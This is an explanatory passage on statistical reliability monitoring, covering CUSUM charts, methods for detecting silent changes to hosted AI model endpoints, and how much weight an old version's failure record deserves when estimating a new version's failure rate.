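Li uses a method that remains valid however often the tester checks the results. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds on each new result that are fair if the claim is true. If the claim is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the tester can raise an alarm at 20 and stop at any time.

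### The cumulative-sum chart

Factories have used an older method since the 1950s, the cumulative-sum or CUSUM chart. Ross and colleagues describe the version for trials that either succeed or fail, which Reynolds and Stoumbos introduced in 1999. To watch for a rise from 1% to 2%, it works as follows:

1. Start with a score of zero.
2. After each failure, add 0.9856. After each success, subtract 0.0144.
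3. If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a fixed limit, h.

The two numbers measure how strongly each outcome favors a rate of 2% over 1%. A failure is twice as likely at 2% as at 1%, while a success is slightly less likely (0.98 against 0.99). The logarithms of these ratios are 0.693 and −0.0102. Dividing both by their difference, 0.703, gives the steps above, which therefore differ by 1.

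The score holds steady on average if one trial in 69 fails. At the old rate of one in 100, it drifts down and stays near zero most of the time. At a rate of one in 50, it climbs by an average of 0.0056 per trial. Without the reset at zero, a long run with few failures would push the score far below zero, and a later rise in failures would take longer to detect.

A higher limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection. With h = 4.8, the chart averages about 10,000 trials between false alarms and about 670 trials to detect the doubling. From a score of zero, six failures within 83 trials or ten within 360 would trigger it. Three failures in 20 trials would not, since they raise the score by less than 3. A chart designed for larger increases in the failure rate would react faster to a burst like that.

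A common approximation gives a delay of about 2,350 trials, much longer than 670. It divides the logarithm of 10,000, which is 9.21, by the average evidence per trial after the doubling, which is 0.0039. That figure is close to the true delay only for a much higher limit, at which false alarms would be millions of trials apart. Even 670 trials is a long delay for a small team, since it takes almost five weeks at 20 trials a day.

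Reynolds and Stoumbos found that updating the score after every item detects changes substantially faster than the traditional approach of grouping items into batches and comparing each batch's failure rate with a limit. Hospitals use the same chart to watch for a rise in deaths or complications. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes software for this purpose and also covers a version that adjusts for each patient's risk, so that an influx of sicker patients doesn't set off an alarm.

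The chart depends heavily on the old rate, which we can only estimate from our 2,000 trials as between about 0.6% and 1.4%. If the rate has been 1.4% all along, the chart gives a false alarm about every 2,000 trials instead of every 10,000. If the old rate is 0.6% and it doubles to 1.2%, the chart takes about 4,000 trials to detect the change instead of 670.

Ross and colleagues measured a similar effect at higher failure rates. Their chart detected a rise from 10% to 20% after 44 trials on average, but took 497 when it was designed on the wrong assumption that the rate would rise from 20% to 30%. Their alternative doesn't require knowing the old rate. After every trial, it applies Fisher's exact test to each point at which the rate could have changed and takes the strongest result, using thresholds set by simulation to keep false alarms rare. This method took 56 trials to detect the rise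 from 10% to 20% when it came after 300 trials, but 163 when it came after only 50, because the shorter record left too little to compare the new trials with.

### Watching hosted models for silent changes

Most people use large AI models through an endpoint, an address on a provider's servers where their software sends requests. A chart of failures can monitor an endpoint if someone grades the answers. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) describes a system that chooses among providers hosting the same model and runs a CUSUM chart on the accuracy of each approved provider. Providers must pass a separate accuracy check before serving users, so the chart only has to catch those that get worse later.

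A chart like this is slow to detect a change in the rate of rare failures, because almost every trial is a success and provides very little evidence. Several groups therefore compare the model's outputs directly, without judging whether they are right. *You've Changed* (2025) compared statistics of text that a model produced at different times, and could detect changes caused by hidden instructions as well as by a new model.

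Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used a cheaper signal, the probabilities that a model assigns to the most likely next words or word fragments, which some endpoints report. They sent the single letter "x" every hour and compared the average probabilities from one day with those from the next. In tests on models they had altered themselves, this method could detect a single step of further training, at a cost of about 14 cents a year per endpoint.

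The researchers followed 189 endpoints from ten providers, some for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes that the providers had not announced, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public, which users might expect to be the most stable. The researchers set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, but they had no independent record of what had changed. They asked four providers about some of the earlier cases. Two did not reply and two would not share details, though one of these, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

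Fewer than a quarter of endpoints report such probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the output. It looks for prompts where two first words are almost equally likely, so that the model alternates between them even at the lowest temperature. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and only one of the words still appears. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

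A third method compares whole sets of answers. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, send 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours and add up the evidence for a change over time. In controlled tests, a new model version or a different numerical precision was detected in the next set. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 sets, or 14,400 requests. On live services, one company's copy of the Kimi K2 model seemed to change at almost every check, while the copy run by the model's own developer never seemed to change. Another provider, Parasail, confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

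These methods detect changes far too small to find by counting failures, but they don't measure the failure rate. A model's choice between two equally likely words can change while the model fails exactly as often as before. If the monitors flagged every slight change and a tester discarded the old record each time, little of that record would be left. An alarm is better used as a reason to run graded trials and check whether failures have become more common.

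The graded trials share a problem with the previous section, which is that the grader may have changed instead of the system. Many companies use a second AI model to grade answers, and its provider can update it without notice. Li's solution is to keep a fixed set of human-graded answers and have the current AI grader regrade some of them at regular intervals. An update to the system can't affect these old answers, so if the grader's level of agreement with the human grades changes, the grader must have changed.

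In Li's experiments, this method correctly attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs after a silent version update. When Li gave the grader stricter instructions, which made the system look worse, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. If both alarms go off close together, the method always attributes the change to the grader, so a real decline in the system at the same time would go unnoticed until someone replaced or recalibrated the grader.

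A single overall rate can also hide a change. Li found that when quality dropped slightly on only one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, while separate monitors for each topic did. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a similar case. Between two rounds of testing under the same model name, one component of the model's bias halved while another stayed the same. The researchers tried to restore the earlier behaviour by requesting the maximum reasoning effort. With this setting the model reasoned before answering in every run, compared with 59% of runs in June, so they treated the configuration as new rather than as a repeat of the old one.

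## How many new trials is an old version's record worth?

Suppose a system failed 2,000 times in 100,000 trials (2%) before an update, and the new version has failed 3 times in 50 (6%). If we add up the counts, our estimate for the new version is 2,003/100,050, or 2.0%. If we ignore the old record, it is 6%. A sensible estimate probably lies between the two, and where it lies depends on how much an update usually changes the failure rate.

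### Starting anew

Some safety engineers ignore the old record on principle. Ladkin (2015), in *Paper on Software Reliability and the Urn Model*, wrote that when software changes, "any statistical assessment has to start anew", and that such assessment is impractical for software that changes constantly. He was defending statistical methods against an assessor who thought nobody could evaluate software reliability. Daniels and Tudor, who reject those methods, take much the same view of updates.

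Under the urn model, this position is strictly correct, because the update may have repainted some of the balls and no number of draws from the old urn can show how many. It is also the cautious choice when a safety case depends on the result and nobody knows how much the update changed.

Discarding the old version's record treats a one-line correction like a complete rewrite, and it makes the estimate less precise. Three failures in 50 trials of the new version give a 95% interval from 1.3% to 16.5%. Most people who knew that the previous version failed 2% of the time would doubt that the new one fails 16% of the time, but an interval based only on the 50 new trials does not take that into account.

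Full pooling, by contrast, gives an interval from 1.9% to 2.1%, which is too narrow unless the update changed almost nothing. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) likewise criticizes pooling the current untreated group with those from earlier experiments, because the calculated variance is too small in many practical settings.

### When pooling beats starting anew

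Let δ be the difference between the two versions' true failure rates. Pooling the samples pulls the estimate towards the old rate, so its average error, or bias, is nearly δ when the old sample is much larger. An estimate from the new sample alone has no bias, but it can be far off by chance. We can compare the two estimates by their mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance.

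Write v for p(1 − p), the variance of a single trial, and treat it as the same for both versions. If the old rate gets weight w and the new rate gets 1 − w, the mean squared error is

w²(δ² + v/N) + (1 − w)²v/n.

Starting anew means w = 0, which leaves v/n. Full pooling means w = N/(N + n). Pooling is better if its error is below v/n, which after dividing by w² becomes

δ² + v/N < (1 + 2n/N) × v/n = v/n + 2v/N.

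Subtracting v/N from both sides gives δ² < v/n + v/N. The right-hand side is the variance of the observed difference between the two samples. Full pooling therefore beats ignoring the old data only if the true difference between the versions is smaller than the standard error of the observed difference.

In the example, that standard error is √(0.0196/50 + 0.0196/100,000), or 1.98 percentage points. Pooling is better than using only the new trials if the new version's true failure rate is below about 4%, and worse if it is higher. The observed gap is 4 points, but this doesn't show that using only the new trials is better, because a version that still failed 2% of the time would produce three or more failures in 50 trials about 8% of the time.

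### Testing first, then pooling

A common approach is to test whether the rates differ, pool the samples if the test finds no significant difference, and discard the old sample if it does. Medical statisticians call this "test-then-pool" and use it to decide whether patients who received the standard treatment in earlier trials can join the comparison group of a new one. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* describes the version for success rates, which uses Fisher's exact test.

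A 5% test usually misses a gap large enough to matter. It detects a difference only when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is one standard error, the break-even point for pooling, sampling error must add more than 0.96 standard errors. That happens 16.9% of the time, and a large error in the opposite direction adds 0.2%, so the test detects the gap about 17% of the time. In the other 83% of cases, the tester pools. When the true gap is slightly larger, pooling is the worse choice, but the tester still pools about as often.

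The calculation uses a normal approximation, which is rough for 50 trials. An exact binomial calculation shows that the test detects a rise from 2% to 4% only 14% of the time. Even if the new version fails 6% of the time, the test misses the change in 65% of samples, and the tester then reports a rate of about 2%.

One more failure can also make the estimate jump. With three failures in 50 trials, the p-value is about 0.08, so the tester pools the two records and reports 2.0%. With four failures, the p-value is about 0.02, so the tester discards the old record and reports 8%.

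The table compares the three methods when the old sample is very large. It shows each method's typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) in units of the new sample's standard error.

| True gap, in standard errors | New data alone | Full pooling | Test at 5%, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.40 |

At the break-even gap, testing first is worse than either extreme. It does protect against very large gaps, which the test nearly always detects.

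Statisticians have known about these problems since at least the 1940s. Bancroft worked out the errors that such tests introduce in *On Biases in Estimation Due to the Use of Preliminary Tests* (1944), and Frederick Mosteller examined whether to pool in a 1948 paper. Paull (1950), in *On a Preliminary Test for Pooling Mean Squares*, found that preliminary tests at the 5% or even the 25% level often disturbed the final analysis enough to produce wrong conclusions. Asano (1960), in *Estimations after Preliminary Test of Significance and Their Applications to Biometrical Researches*, showed that even when two populations have the same mean, estimating after a test gives an unbiased estimate with a larger mean squared error than simple pooling.

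One response is to pool less readily. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, a review of medical methods, notes that analysts can set the significance level according to how much they trust the old data. For the related problem of pooling two estimates of a variance, *Estimation of variance after a preliminary test of homogeneity* (1975) found that the best rule is to pool only if the ratio of the two estimates is 1 or less. With samples of equal size, the ratio exceeds 1 half the time even when the true variances are equal, so the best test has a false-alarm rate of 50% rather than 5%.

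Another response is to reverse the burden of proof and pool only if the data show that the rates are close. *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* (Yang, Liu and Evans, 2026) develops a method of this kind for clinical trials, designed to keep false findings of a treatment effect at the intended rate. Such a method would be of little use with 50 new trials. If the tester wanted evidence that the new rate was within 2 percentage points of the old one, even 50 trials without a failure would be evidence only that the new rate was below about 6%, so the tester would discard the old record whatever the result.

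Both kinds of test still lead to using either all of the old data or none of it. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), a review of ways to borrow patients from outside a trial, objects that this ignores how large the difference is and so cannot strike the best balance between bias and variance. *A Generalization of a Preliminary Testing Procedure for Pooling Data* (Huntsberger, 1955) had already proposed replacing the yes-or-no decision with a weight that depends on the test result, and showed that this gives more control over the harm that pooling can do.

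### The effective size of the old record

Medical researchers have also long asked how much weight to give old data. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* credits Stuart Pocock with asking, in an early paper, how many additional patients the historical data provide. For failure rates, we can answer that question by finding the weight w that minimizes the mean squared error.

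We don't know δ, but we may know how much updates typically change the rate. That typical change is the between-version spread, τ, which people can estimate from the records of several earlier versions. Assume for now that an update is as likely to raise the rate as to lower it. Then δ is zero on average and δ² averages τ², so the average error is

w²(τ² + v/N) + (1 − w)²v/n.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

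w/(1 − w) = (v/n)/(τ² + v/N).

If the old record counted as E trials and the new one as n, the ratio of their weights would be E/n. The two ratios match when

E = 1/(1/N + τ²/(p(1 − p))).

E is the effective sample size of the old record, measured in trials of the new version. When τ is zero, E equals N and we pool all the old trials in full. Otherwise, as N grows, 1/N shrinks towards zero and E approaches a ceiling of p(1 − p)/τ².

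An old version's record is worth only a limited number of new trials, however long it is, because lengthening it only improves our estimate of the old version's failure rate. Martz and Waller (1978), in *An Exploratory Comparison of Methods for Combining Failure-Rate Data*, explained this for nuclear power plant components, whose failure rates came from a survey of more than 200 experts and consultants. More data from each source reduces the error in that source's estimated rate, but not the true differences between sources.

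If τ is one percentage point and p is 2%, the ceiling is 0.0196/0.0001, or 196 trials. The old record's 100,000 trials have an effective size of 195.6, or about 196, a reduction of 99.8%. At a 2% failure rate, 196 trials contain 3.9 failures. Adding the new results gives 6.9 failures in 246 trials, a combined failure rate of 2.8%.

We can get the same answer from a prior. A Beta distribution with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of one percentage point is equivalent to about 195 imagined trials with 3.9 failures. After updating on the 50 real trials, the 95% interval for p is about 1.1% to 5.2%. This is much wider than the pooled interval and much narrower than the one from the new data alone.

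If τ really is one point, the discounted combination also has the smallest typical error of the three methods, at 0.89 points, compared with 1.00 for full pooling and 1.98 for the new data alone. Most of the gain comes from using the old record at all. Discounting that record reduces the error a little further and prevents the false precision of full pooling.

### How the answer depends on τ

If τ is only 0.1 points, the ceiling rises to 19,600 trials, because it is inversely proportional to the square of τ. The old record is then worth about 16,400 trials, and the estimate is 2.01%. The three failures in 50 new trials barely change the estimate, because a typical update moves the rate by far less than the 4-point gap between the new and old observed rates.

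The old record is worth less after several updates. If the changes are independent, their variances add, so the typical total change after four updates is √4 = 2 times τ. If τ is one percentage point, the most the old record can be worth falls from 196 new trials to 49.

| Assumption | Worth of 100,000 old trials | Estimate for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 100,000 | 2.00% |
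| One update, τ = 0.1 points | 16,400 | 2.01% |
| Four updates, τ = 0.1 points | 4,670 | 2.04% |
| One update, τ = 1 point | 196 | 2.8% |
| Four updates, τ = 1 point | 49 | 4.0% |
| Start anew | 0 | 6.0% |

After four updates with τ at one point, full pooling and starting anew each have a typical error of about 2.0 points. Combining the samples with the right weight reduces the error to 1.4 points.

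The figure of 49 trials depends on a strong assumption, that updates change the rate independently. If every update moved the rate by one point in the same direction, the total change would be four points, and the old record would be worth only 12 trials. Updates may also partly undo one another, in which case a record from four versions ago is worth more than 49 trials.

Once the record's worth is near its ceiling, more old trials add little. When τ is one percentage point, 1,000 old trials are worth 164 new ones and 10,000 are worth 192. Correlation between old trials matters less for the same reason. If repeated prompts produced a design effect of 30.7, the 100,000 old trials would be equivalent to 3,260 independent ones, but the record would still be worth 185 new trials.

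The ceiling is easier to judge as a number of failures, which is about (p/τ)² for small p. A record at its ceiling counts as four failures if a typical update changes the rate by half its value, as in the main example, and as one if it changes the rate by its whole value, so a few failures of the new version can outweigh thousands of the old one's.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, reached nearly the same formula by looking for the weight that best predicts the new outcomes, with a penalty for giving low probability to what happens. For trials with two outcomes and a small gap, the result is 1/E = 1/N + δ²/(p(1 − p)), which is our formula with the actual squared gap in place of its average.

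In one of Reznik's exact calculations, the success rate was 30% in 1,000 old trials and 50% in the new ones. The formula made the old record worth six new trials, and the exact best value was 5.4. Full pooling had about 21 times the penalty of the best discount, and Reznik notes that using a large, incompatible record at full weight is far worse than having no record.

Reznik also finds that a rough idea of the gap is enough, because the penalty changes slowly near the best weight. The mean squared error also changes slowly there. If τ is really one point but we assume half a point, the typical error rises only from 0.89 to 0.95 points. If we assume two points, it rises to 1.12. But these figures are averages over many updates. In our example, the estimate is 2.2% if we assume half a point and 4.0% if we assume two, so if a buyer's limit is 3%, whether the new version passes depends on the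 choice of τ.

### A clinical example

Discounts this large also occur in practice. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of secukinumab, a drug for a chronic inflammatory disease of the spine. In the trial, 24 patients received the drug and only six received a placebo, because eight earlier trials had recorded how 513 patients responded to a placebo. The response rates in those earlier trials ranged from 12% to 37%, so the researchers couldn't count the 513 patients as if they had taken part in the new trial.

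The 513 patients were worth 26 under a definition that compares variances, as ours does, and 36 under the definition that Neuenschwander and colleagues prefer. A third definition gave 57 or 91, depending on which of two close approximations to the same prior the analyst used.

The definitions agree for simple priors, such as a single Beta distribution with many failures and successes, but not for priors with long tails. Neuenschwander and colleagues choose between them by requiring that, for example, 50 more trials raise the expected effective size by 50. Of the definitions they compared, only theirs always meets this requirement. The difference between 26 and 36 matters for planning a study, but either figure is far closer to the truth than 513.

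### Discounting each old trial

Instead of choosing an effective size, many medical statisticians choose a discount for each old observation. Ibrahim and Chen proposed the best-known method, the power prior, in 2000. If the old sample had F failures in N trials, its likelihood (the probability of those results for a given p) is proportional to

p^F × (1 − p)^(N − F).

The power prior raises this to a power a₀ between 0 and 1, which gives

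p^(a₀F) × (1 − p)^(a₀(N − F)).

This is the likelihood of a₀F failures in a₀N trials, so each old trial counts as a fraction a₀ of a new one. *From priors to performance* (2026) notes that a₀ = 0 leaves only the analyst's prior from before the old data, while a₀ = 1 uses the old data in full. The software paper *hdbayes* (2025) gives the effective size as a₀N. If there are several old samples, each can have its own discount, and *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* (2017) adds up the discounted trials to get the total.

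Reducing 100,000 trials to an effective 196 requires an a₀ of about 0.002. Analysts are unlikely to choose a number that small unless they calculate the effective size. Even a 90% discount leaves 10,000 trials and an estimate of 2.02%. The right a₀ also depends on the size of the old sample. With a million old trials, an a₀ of 0.002 would leave about 2,000, ten times the ceiling.

Discounting all the old trials is more accurate than keeping 196 of them and throwing the rest away, because a random selection of 196 has its own sampling error and the full record has almost none. In the example, keeping only 196 would raise the typical error from 0.89 to 1.20 points. Reznik proves a general version of this result for his measure of prediction.

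Analysts can also give a₀ a prior and estimate the discount from the data. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and Held, 2022) shows that this method never fully pools the old and new data, even when they match perfectly. Reznik regards that as a real loss. He is less worried by the finding that the estimated a₀ falls to zero as the samples grow if the rates differ at all, because the best a₀ also falls to zero as N grows, while the effective size a₀N stays close to its upper limit.

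A fixed discount gives the old record the same weight however badly the samples disagree, a weakness that test-then-pool does not share. If 10 of the 50 new trials had failed, the discounted estimate would be 5.7%, far below the new sample's rate of 20%. An update that typically moves the rate by one point could hardly explain such a high rate. *From priors to performance* describes a prior that handles such cases by mixing the old record with a vague alternative. Suppose we give 90% of the weight to our Beta prior and 10% to the possibility that the update made every failure rate equally likely. After 3 failures in 50, the estimate is 3.0%, close to the original 2.8%. After 10 failures, it is 21%, because the results have shifted nearly all the weight to the alternative.

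### Forgetting

Teams that release updates often may prefer a rule that reduces the weight of old trials automatically. In exponential forgetting, we multiply all the old counts by a fixed factor at each update, then add the new version's results. A trial from four versions ago is therefore weighted by the fourth power of that factor.

Let E be the effective size before an update and C the ceiling p(1 − p)/τ². The effective-size formula gives 1/(1/E + 1/C) after the update, so the right factor to multiply E by is C/(C + E). A record should therefore lose most of its weight at the first update if E is much larger than C, and little if E is much smaller.

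If a team runs the same number of trials on every version, the record's size just before each update settles at a fixed value, and the factor becomes constant. With 50 trials per version and a ceiling of 196, that size is 127 trials. Each update reduces it to 77, and the next 50 trials bring it back to 127. The right factor is therefore 77/127, or 0.61.

Discounting old trials by a constant factor works badly when a team starts with a very large record. If we halved the counts at every update, 100,000 trials would count as 50,000 after the first update, when they should count as 195, and as 6,250 after the fourth, when they should count as 49. The count would not fall to 195 until the ninth update.

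If the tester doesn't know when updates happen, as with hosted models that providers change silently, they can apply the factor after every trial. A factor of 0.995 gives the latest trial a weight of 1, the one before it 0.995, and so on, and the weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.995), or 200 trials. But older trials then lose weight even while the system stays the same.

If there has been only one update, the tester shouldn't keep discounting the old record more heavily as new trials come in, because its share of the total weight already shrinks. A record worth 196 effective trials has 80% of the weight after 50 new trials and 16% after 1,000. Reznik shows that, for small differences, no schedule of further reductions improves on a constant discount. He adds that gradually discounting older trials becomes reasonable when the current rate keeps drifting, because recent trials then go out of date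 as well.

### Very rare failures

The formula works best when τ is well below p. Its derivation assumes that an update can raise or lower the rate by about the same amount, which is impossible if the typical change is larger than the rate. For example, a rate of 0.01% can fall by at most 0.01 percentage points, even if an update could raise it by one percentage point.

A Beta prior avoids negative rates, but it can put implausibly high probability on rates near zero. Suppose the old rate is 1 in 10,000 and τ is three times that. The matching Beta distribution is equivalent to about 1,100 trials with a ninth of a failure. It gives about a 50% probability that the new version fails less than a hundredth as often as the old one, though few people would expect so large an improvement from an ordinary update.

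Such a prior also lets a run without failures lower the estimate too much. After 1,000 new trials without a failure, the estimate would fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 19,000. But a version no better than the old one would get the same result 90% of the time, so the result is very weak evidence of improvement.

Neuenschwander and colleagues found that their measure of effective size, when applied directly to the failure rate, is undefined if the Beta distribution contains less than one imagined failure. Our example falls below that limit after four updates with τ at one percentage point, when the old record is worth 49 trials and 0.98 of a failure. The measure works when they apply it to the logarithm of the odds instead.

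On that scale, an update multiplies or divides the odds instead of adding or subtracting percentage points. For rare failures, the odds are almost the same as the failure rate, so a standard deviation of 0.7 means that a typical update roughly doubles or halves the rate. The old record is then worth at most about 1/(0.7² × p) new trials, the number in which about two failures are expected. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that is about 20,000 trials.

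A record with no failures needs separate treatment. If the old version had passed all 100,000 trials, its observed failure rate would be zero, and putting p = 0 into the effective-size formula would make the record worth nothing. Switching to log-odds doesn't help. In this case the tester needs priors for both the old rate and the change, and with so few failures, both priors will strongly affect the answer.

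## How can the records of several versions set the discount?

How much an old record is worth depends on τ, and we can't estimate τ from trials of a single version. We need the records of several versions.

### A two-level model

Suppose the true failure rates of a system's versions vary around an average, μ, with standard deviation τ. Each version's rate is a random draw from this common distribution, and its trials are draws from its own urn. Statisticians call this two-level model a hierarchical or random-effects model.

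Until now, τ has stood for the typical change from one version to the next. In this model, it is the typical distance between a version's rate and the family average. Two versions chosen at random then typically differ by √2 × τ, because each has its own distance from the average.

The model assumes that the versions are exchangeable. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, explain that products are similar in this sense if someone who has not yet seen them in use would have no preference when asked to predict which will be the most reliable. That person may be quite sure that the products' failure rates differ, as long as nothing known in advance shows which is lower.

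### Estimating τ from five versions

Suppose five versions have had 10,000 trials each, with observed failure rates of 1%, 2%, 1.5%, 4% and 1.5%. The rates average 2%. Their squared distances from that average add up to 5.5 square percentage points, and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of versions) gives a variance of 1.375.

Part of this variance comes from chance within each sample. On average,

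variance of the observed rates = τ² + average of p(1 − p)/n,

where n is the number of trials of each version. The chance part is only about 0.02 here, so τ² is about 1.36 and τ is about 1.2 points.

If we use the average of the five rates to predict the rate of a sixth version, we can be wrong for two reasons. The sixth version will have its own distance from μ, with variance τ², and the average of k versions misses μ with a variance of about τ²/k. The records of k versions, each with many trials, are therefore worth at most

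p(1 − p)/(τ²(1 + 1/k))

trials of the new version. This is the ceiling from the previous section with an allowance for not knowing μ. With p at 2%, it gives:

| Old versions on record | Worth in trials of the new version |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72 |
| 2 | 96 |
| 5 | 120 |
| 20 | 138 |
| No limit | 145 |

The 50,000 old trials count as much as about 120 new ones, or 145 if we treat the average failure rate as known. If the sixth version fails 3 times in 50 trials, we add those to the discounted old record of 2.4 failures in 120 trials and estimate its failure rate at 3.2%. Pooling all the trials without a discount would give 2.0%.

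### Five versions are a small sample

The 50,000 trials come from only five versions, and the number of versions limits how well we can know τ. If the rates follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for τ runs from about 0.7 to 3.4 points. Across that interval, the value of the old trials falls from about 340 new trials to about 14, and the estimate for the sixth version rises from 2.5% to 5.1%. More trials of the same five versions would hardly narrow these ranges, since chance within the samples accounts for less than 2% of the variance. With twenty versions and the same spread, the old trials would be worth between about 65 and 240 new ones.

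A single version can change the discount. After the first three versions, with rates of 1%, 2% and 1.5%, a team would have put τ at about 0.5 points and counted its 30,000 trials as about 470 new ones. The fourth version had a failure rate of 4%. If 50 trials had produced two failures, the expected number, the team would have estimated its rate at 1.7%.

The discount also depends on the scale. On the log-odds scale, a typical version's odds of failure differ from the middle of the family by a factor of about 1.7, and the same 50,000 trials are worth about 175 new ones instead of 120. Before anyone tests the sixth version, a 95% range for its failure rate is about 0.4% to 8%.

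Subtracting the chance part becomes unreliable when each version has few trials. With 50 trials per version and the same τ, the chance part would be 3.9 square points, almost three times τ². About 40% of the time, the observed rates would vary less than expected from chance alone, and the subtraction would give zero or a negative number, which taken at face value would mean pooling all the records without a discount.

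Shultis, Tillman and colleagues studied this problem for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Bayesian Analysis of Component Failure Data* (1979). They compared four ways of fitting a Beta distribution to the failure rates of similar components, using records of emergency diesel engines at nuclear plants and 6,500 simulated data sets. Only the simplest method, which sets the variance of the Beta distribution equal to the variance of the observed rates with nothing subtracted, always gave realistic answers. With ten or fewer components, the others sometimes failed, and two of them sometimes produced a spread that was far too small.

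The simplest method overstates τ, so old data count for too little. Shultis and colleagues regard its results as slightly more conservative for safety, but for five versions with 50 trials each, leaving out the subtraction would typically cut the ceiling from 120 new trials to about 31.

A test for differences between the versions is unreliable when the samples are small. The National Academies' *Combining Information in Practice*, part of a report on testing the US Army's Stryker vehicles, recommends calculating each source's failure rate and its uncertainty separately before pooling. But it warns that with small data sets, people seldom reject the assumption of equal rates unless the differences are large. A tester who finds no significant difference between five versions should still allow for a τ above zero.

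Correlated trials cause the opposite error. Suppose each version ran its own 100 prompts 100 times each, with a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same prompt. The chance part of the variance is then about 31 times as large, τ falls to 0.9 points, and the old trials can be worth at most about 210 new ones, up from 120. But if all five versions ran the same prompts, much of the error would move all five rates together without adding to their spread, so subtracting the full chance variance would make τ too small.

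### The average of a family

Meta-analysts use the same model to average the results of several studies. They give each sample a weight of

1/(p(1 − p)/n + τ²).

When τ is zero, this weighting is the same as pooling. Otherwise no weight can exceed 1/τ², however large the sample. If an old version has 100,000 trials and a new one has 50, pooling gives the old version 99.95% of the weight. With τ at 1.2 percentage points, its share falls to about 80%.

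The resulting figure estimates μ, the average failure rate of the family, and is easy to mistake for the failure rate of a particular version. Suppose the sixth version failed in 6% of a million trials. We would know its failure rate almost perfectly, but the random-effects average would be 2.7%, because the six versions would be weighted nearly equally.

To estimate the current version's rate, we then combine its own trials with the forecast from the other versions. With a million trials, this gives 6.0%. With 3 failures in 50, it gives the 3.2% we found above, whereas the average of all six versions would be 2.2%. The headline average from meta-analysis software estimates the average rate across the family of versions, not the current version's rate.

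For a regulator, the right question may be how reliable a company's releases usually are. The National Academies describe random effects as a way to make statements about a collection of failure rates that are too different to pool, provided the rates can reasonably be viewed as a random selection from some population. They note that including more sources gives more data but makes it less clear which population the data describe.

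### When no version has ever failed

The formula for τ doesn't work if no version has failed, because the observed rates are all zero. Littlewood and Wright studied this case because it is the most favorable evidence a safety engineer can have, and so shows the most that earlier products can contribute.

In the model, each product's failure rate comes from a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, which describe the product family. Because a and b are unknown, they have a prior too. In the main example, three earlier products have each passed 10 million demands without a failure, and an assessor wants to know the probability that a fourth will pass its next 10 million.

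| Belief about the family | No data | Three clean earlier products | Clean record of its own | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very vague (a from 0 to 1, b from 1 to 2) | 6% | 75% | 96% | 99% |
| Average failure rate at most 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 75% | 94% | 98% |
| Average failure rate at most 1 in 100,000 | 96.9% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| a and b almost exactly known | 87% | 87% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

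Littlewood and Wright conclude that earlier products raise confidence in a new one "only modestly". The rise from 6% to 75% is large, but it still leaves a one-in-four chance of a failure after 30 million clean demands on similar products. If the fourth product itself has had as many clean demands as just one of the others, the chance is only 4%. Adding the earlier products' records reduces it to 1%, and Littlewood and Wright think this reduction may be worth having because the evidence costs little or nothing.

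The last two rows show when earlier products contribute almost nothing. More good news about the family changes little for someone who already believes that it is excellent. If someone knows a and b, they have nothing to learn about the family, so only the product's own record can change the forecast.

Littlewood and Wright noticed that the figure of 75% barely changed between several vague priors. They conjectured that after k − 1 clean products, the chance that the next one is also clean tends towards (k − 1)/k. When b is close to 1, a product passes n demands with a probability of roughly n^(−a) = e^(−a ln n). If a is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average of this probability is about 1/ln n. For 10 million demands that is 1/16.1, or 6%, as in the table. The chance that three products all pass is about 1/(3 ln n), and the chance that four do is about 1/(4 ln n).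 Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a fourth product passes after three have, which is 3/4 whatever n is.

The number of earlier products matters more than the length of their records. If each of the three earlier products had passed a billion demands instead of 10 million, the fourth product's chance of passing 10 million would rise only from 75% to 79%. If thirty earlier products had each passed 10 million demands, it would rise to about 97%. Littlewood and Wright note that engineers are far more likely to have a great deal of data on a few products than some data on many.

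*Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products* (Littlewood and Wright, 1996) extended the model to a product that moves to a new environment. Each combination of product and environment counts as a member of the family. When a fourth site installs a program that has run without failure at three others, those three records are therefore treated like the records of three products that never failed.

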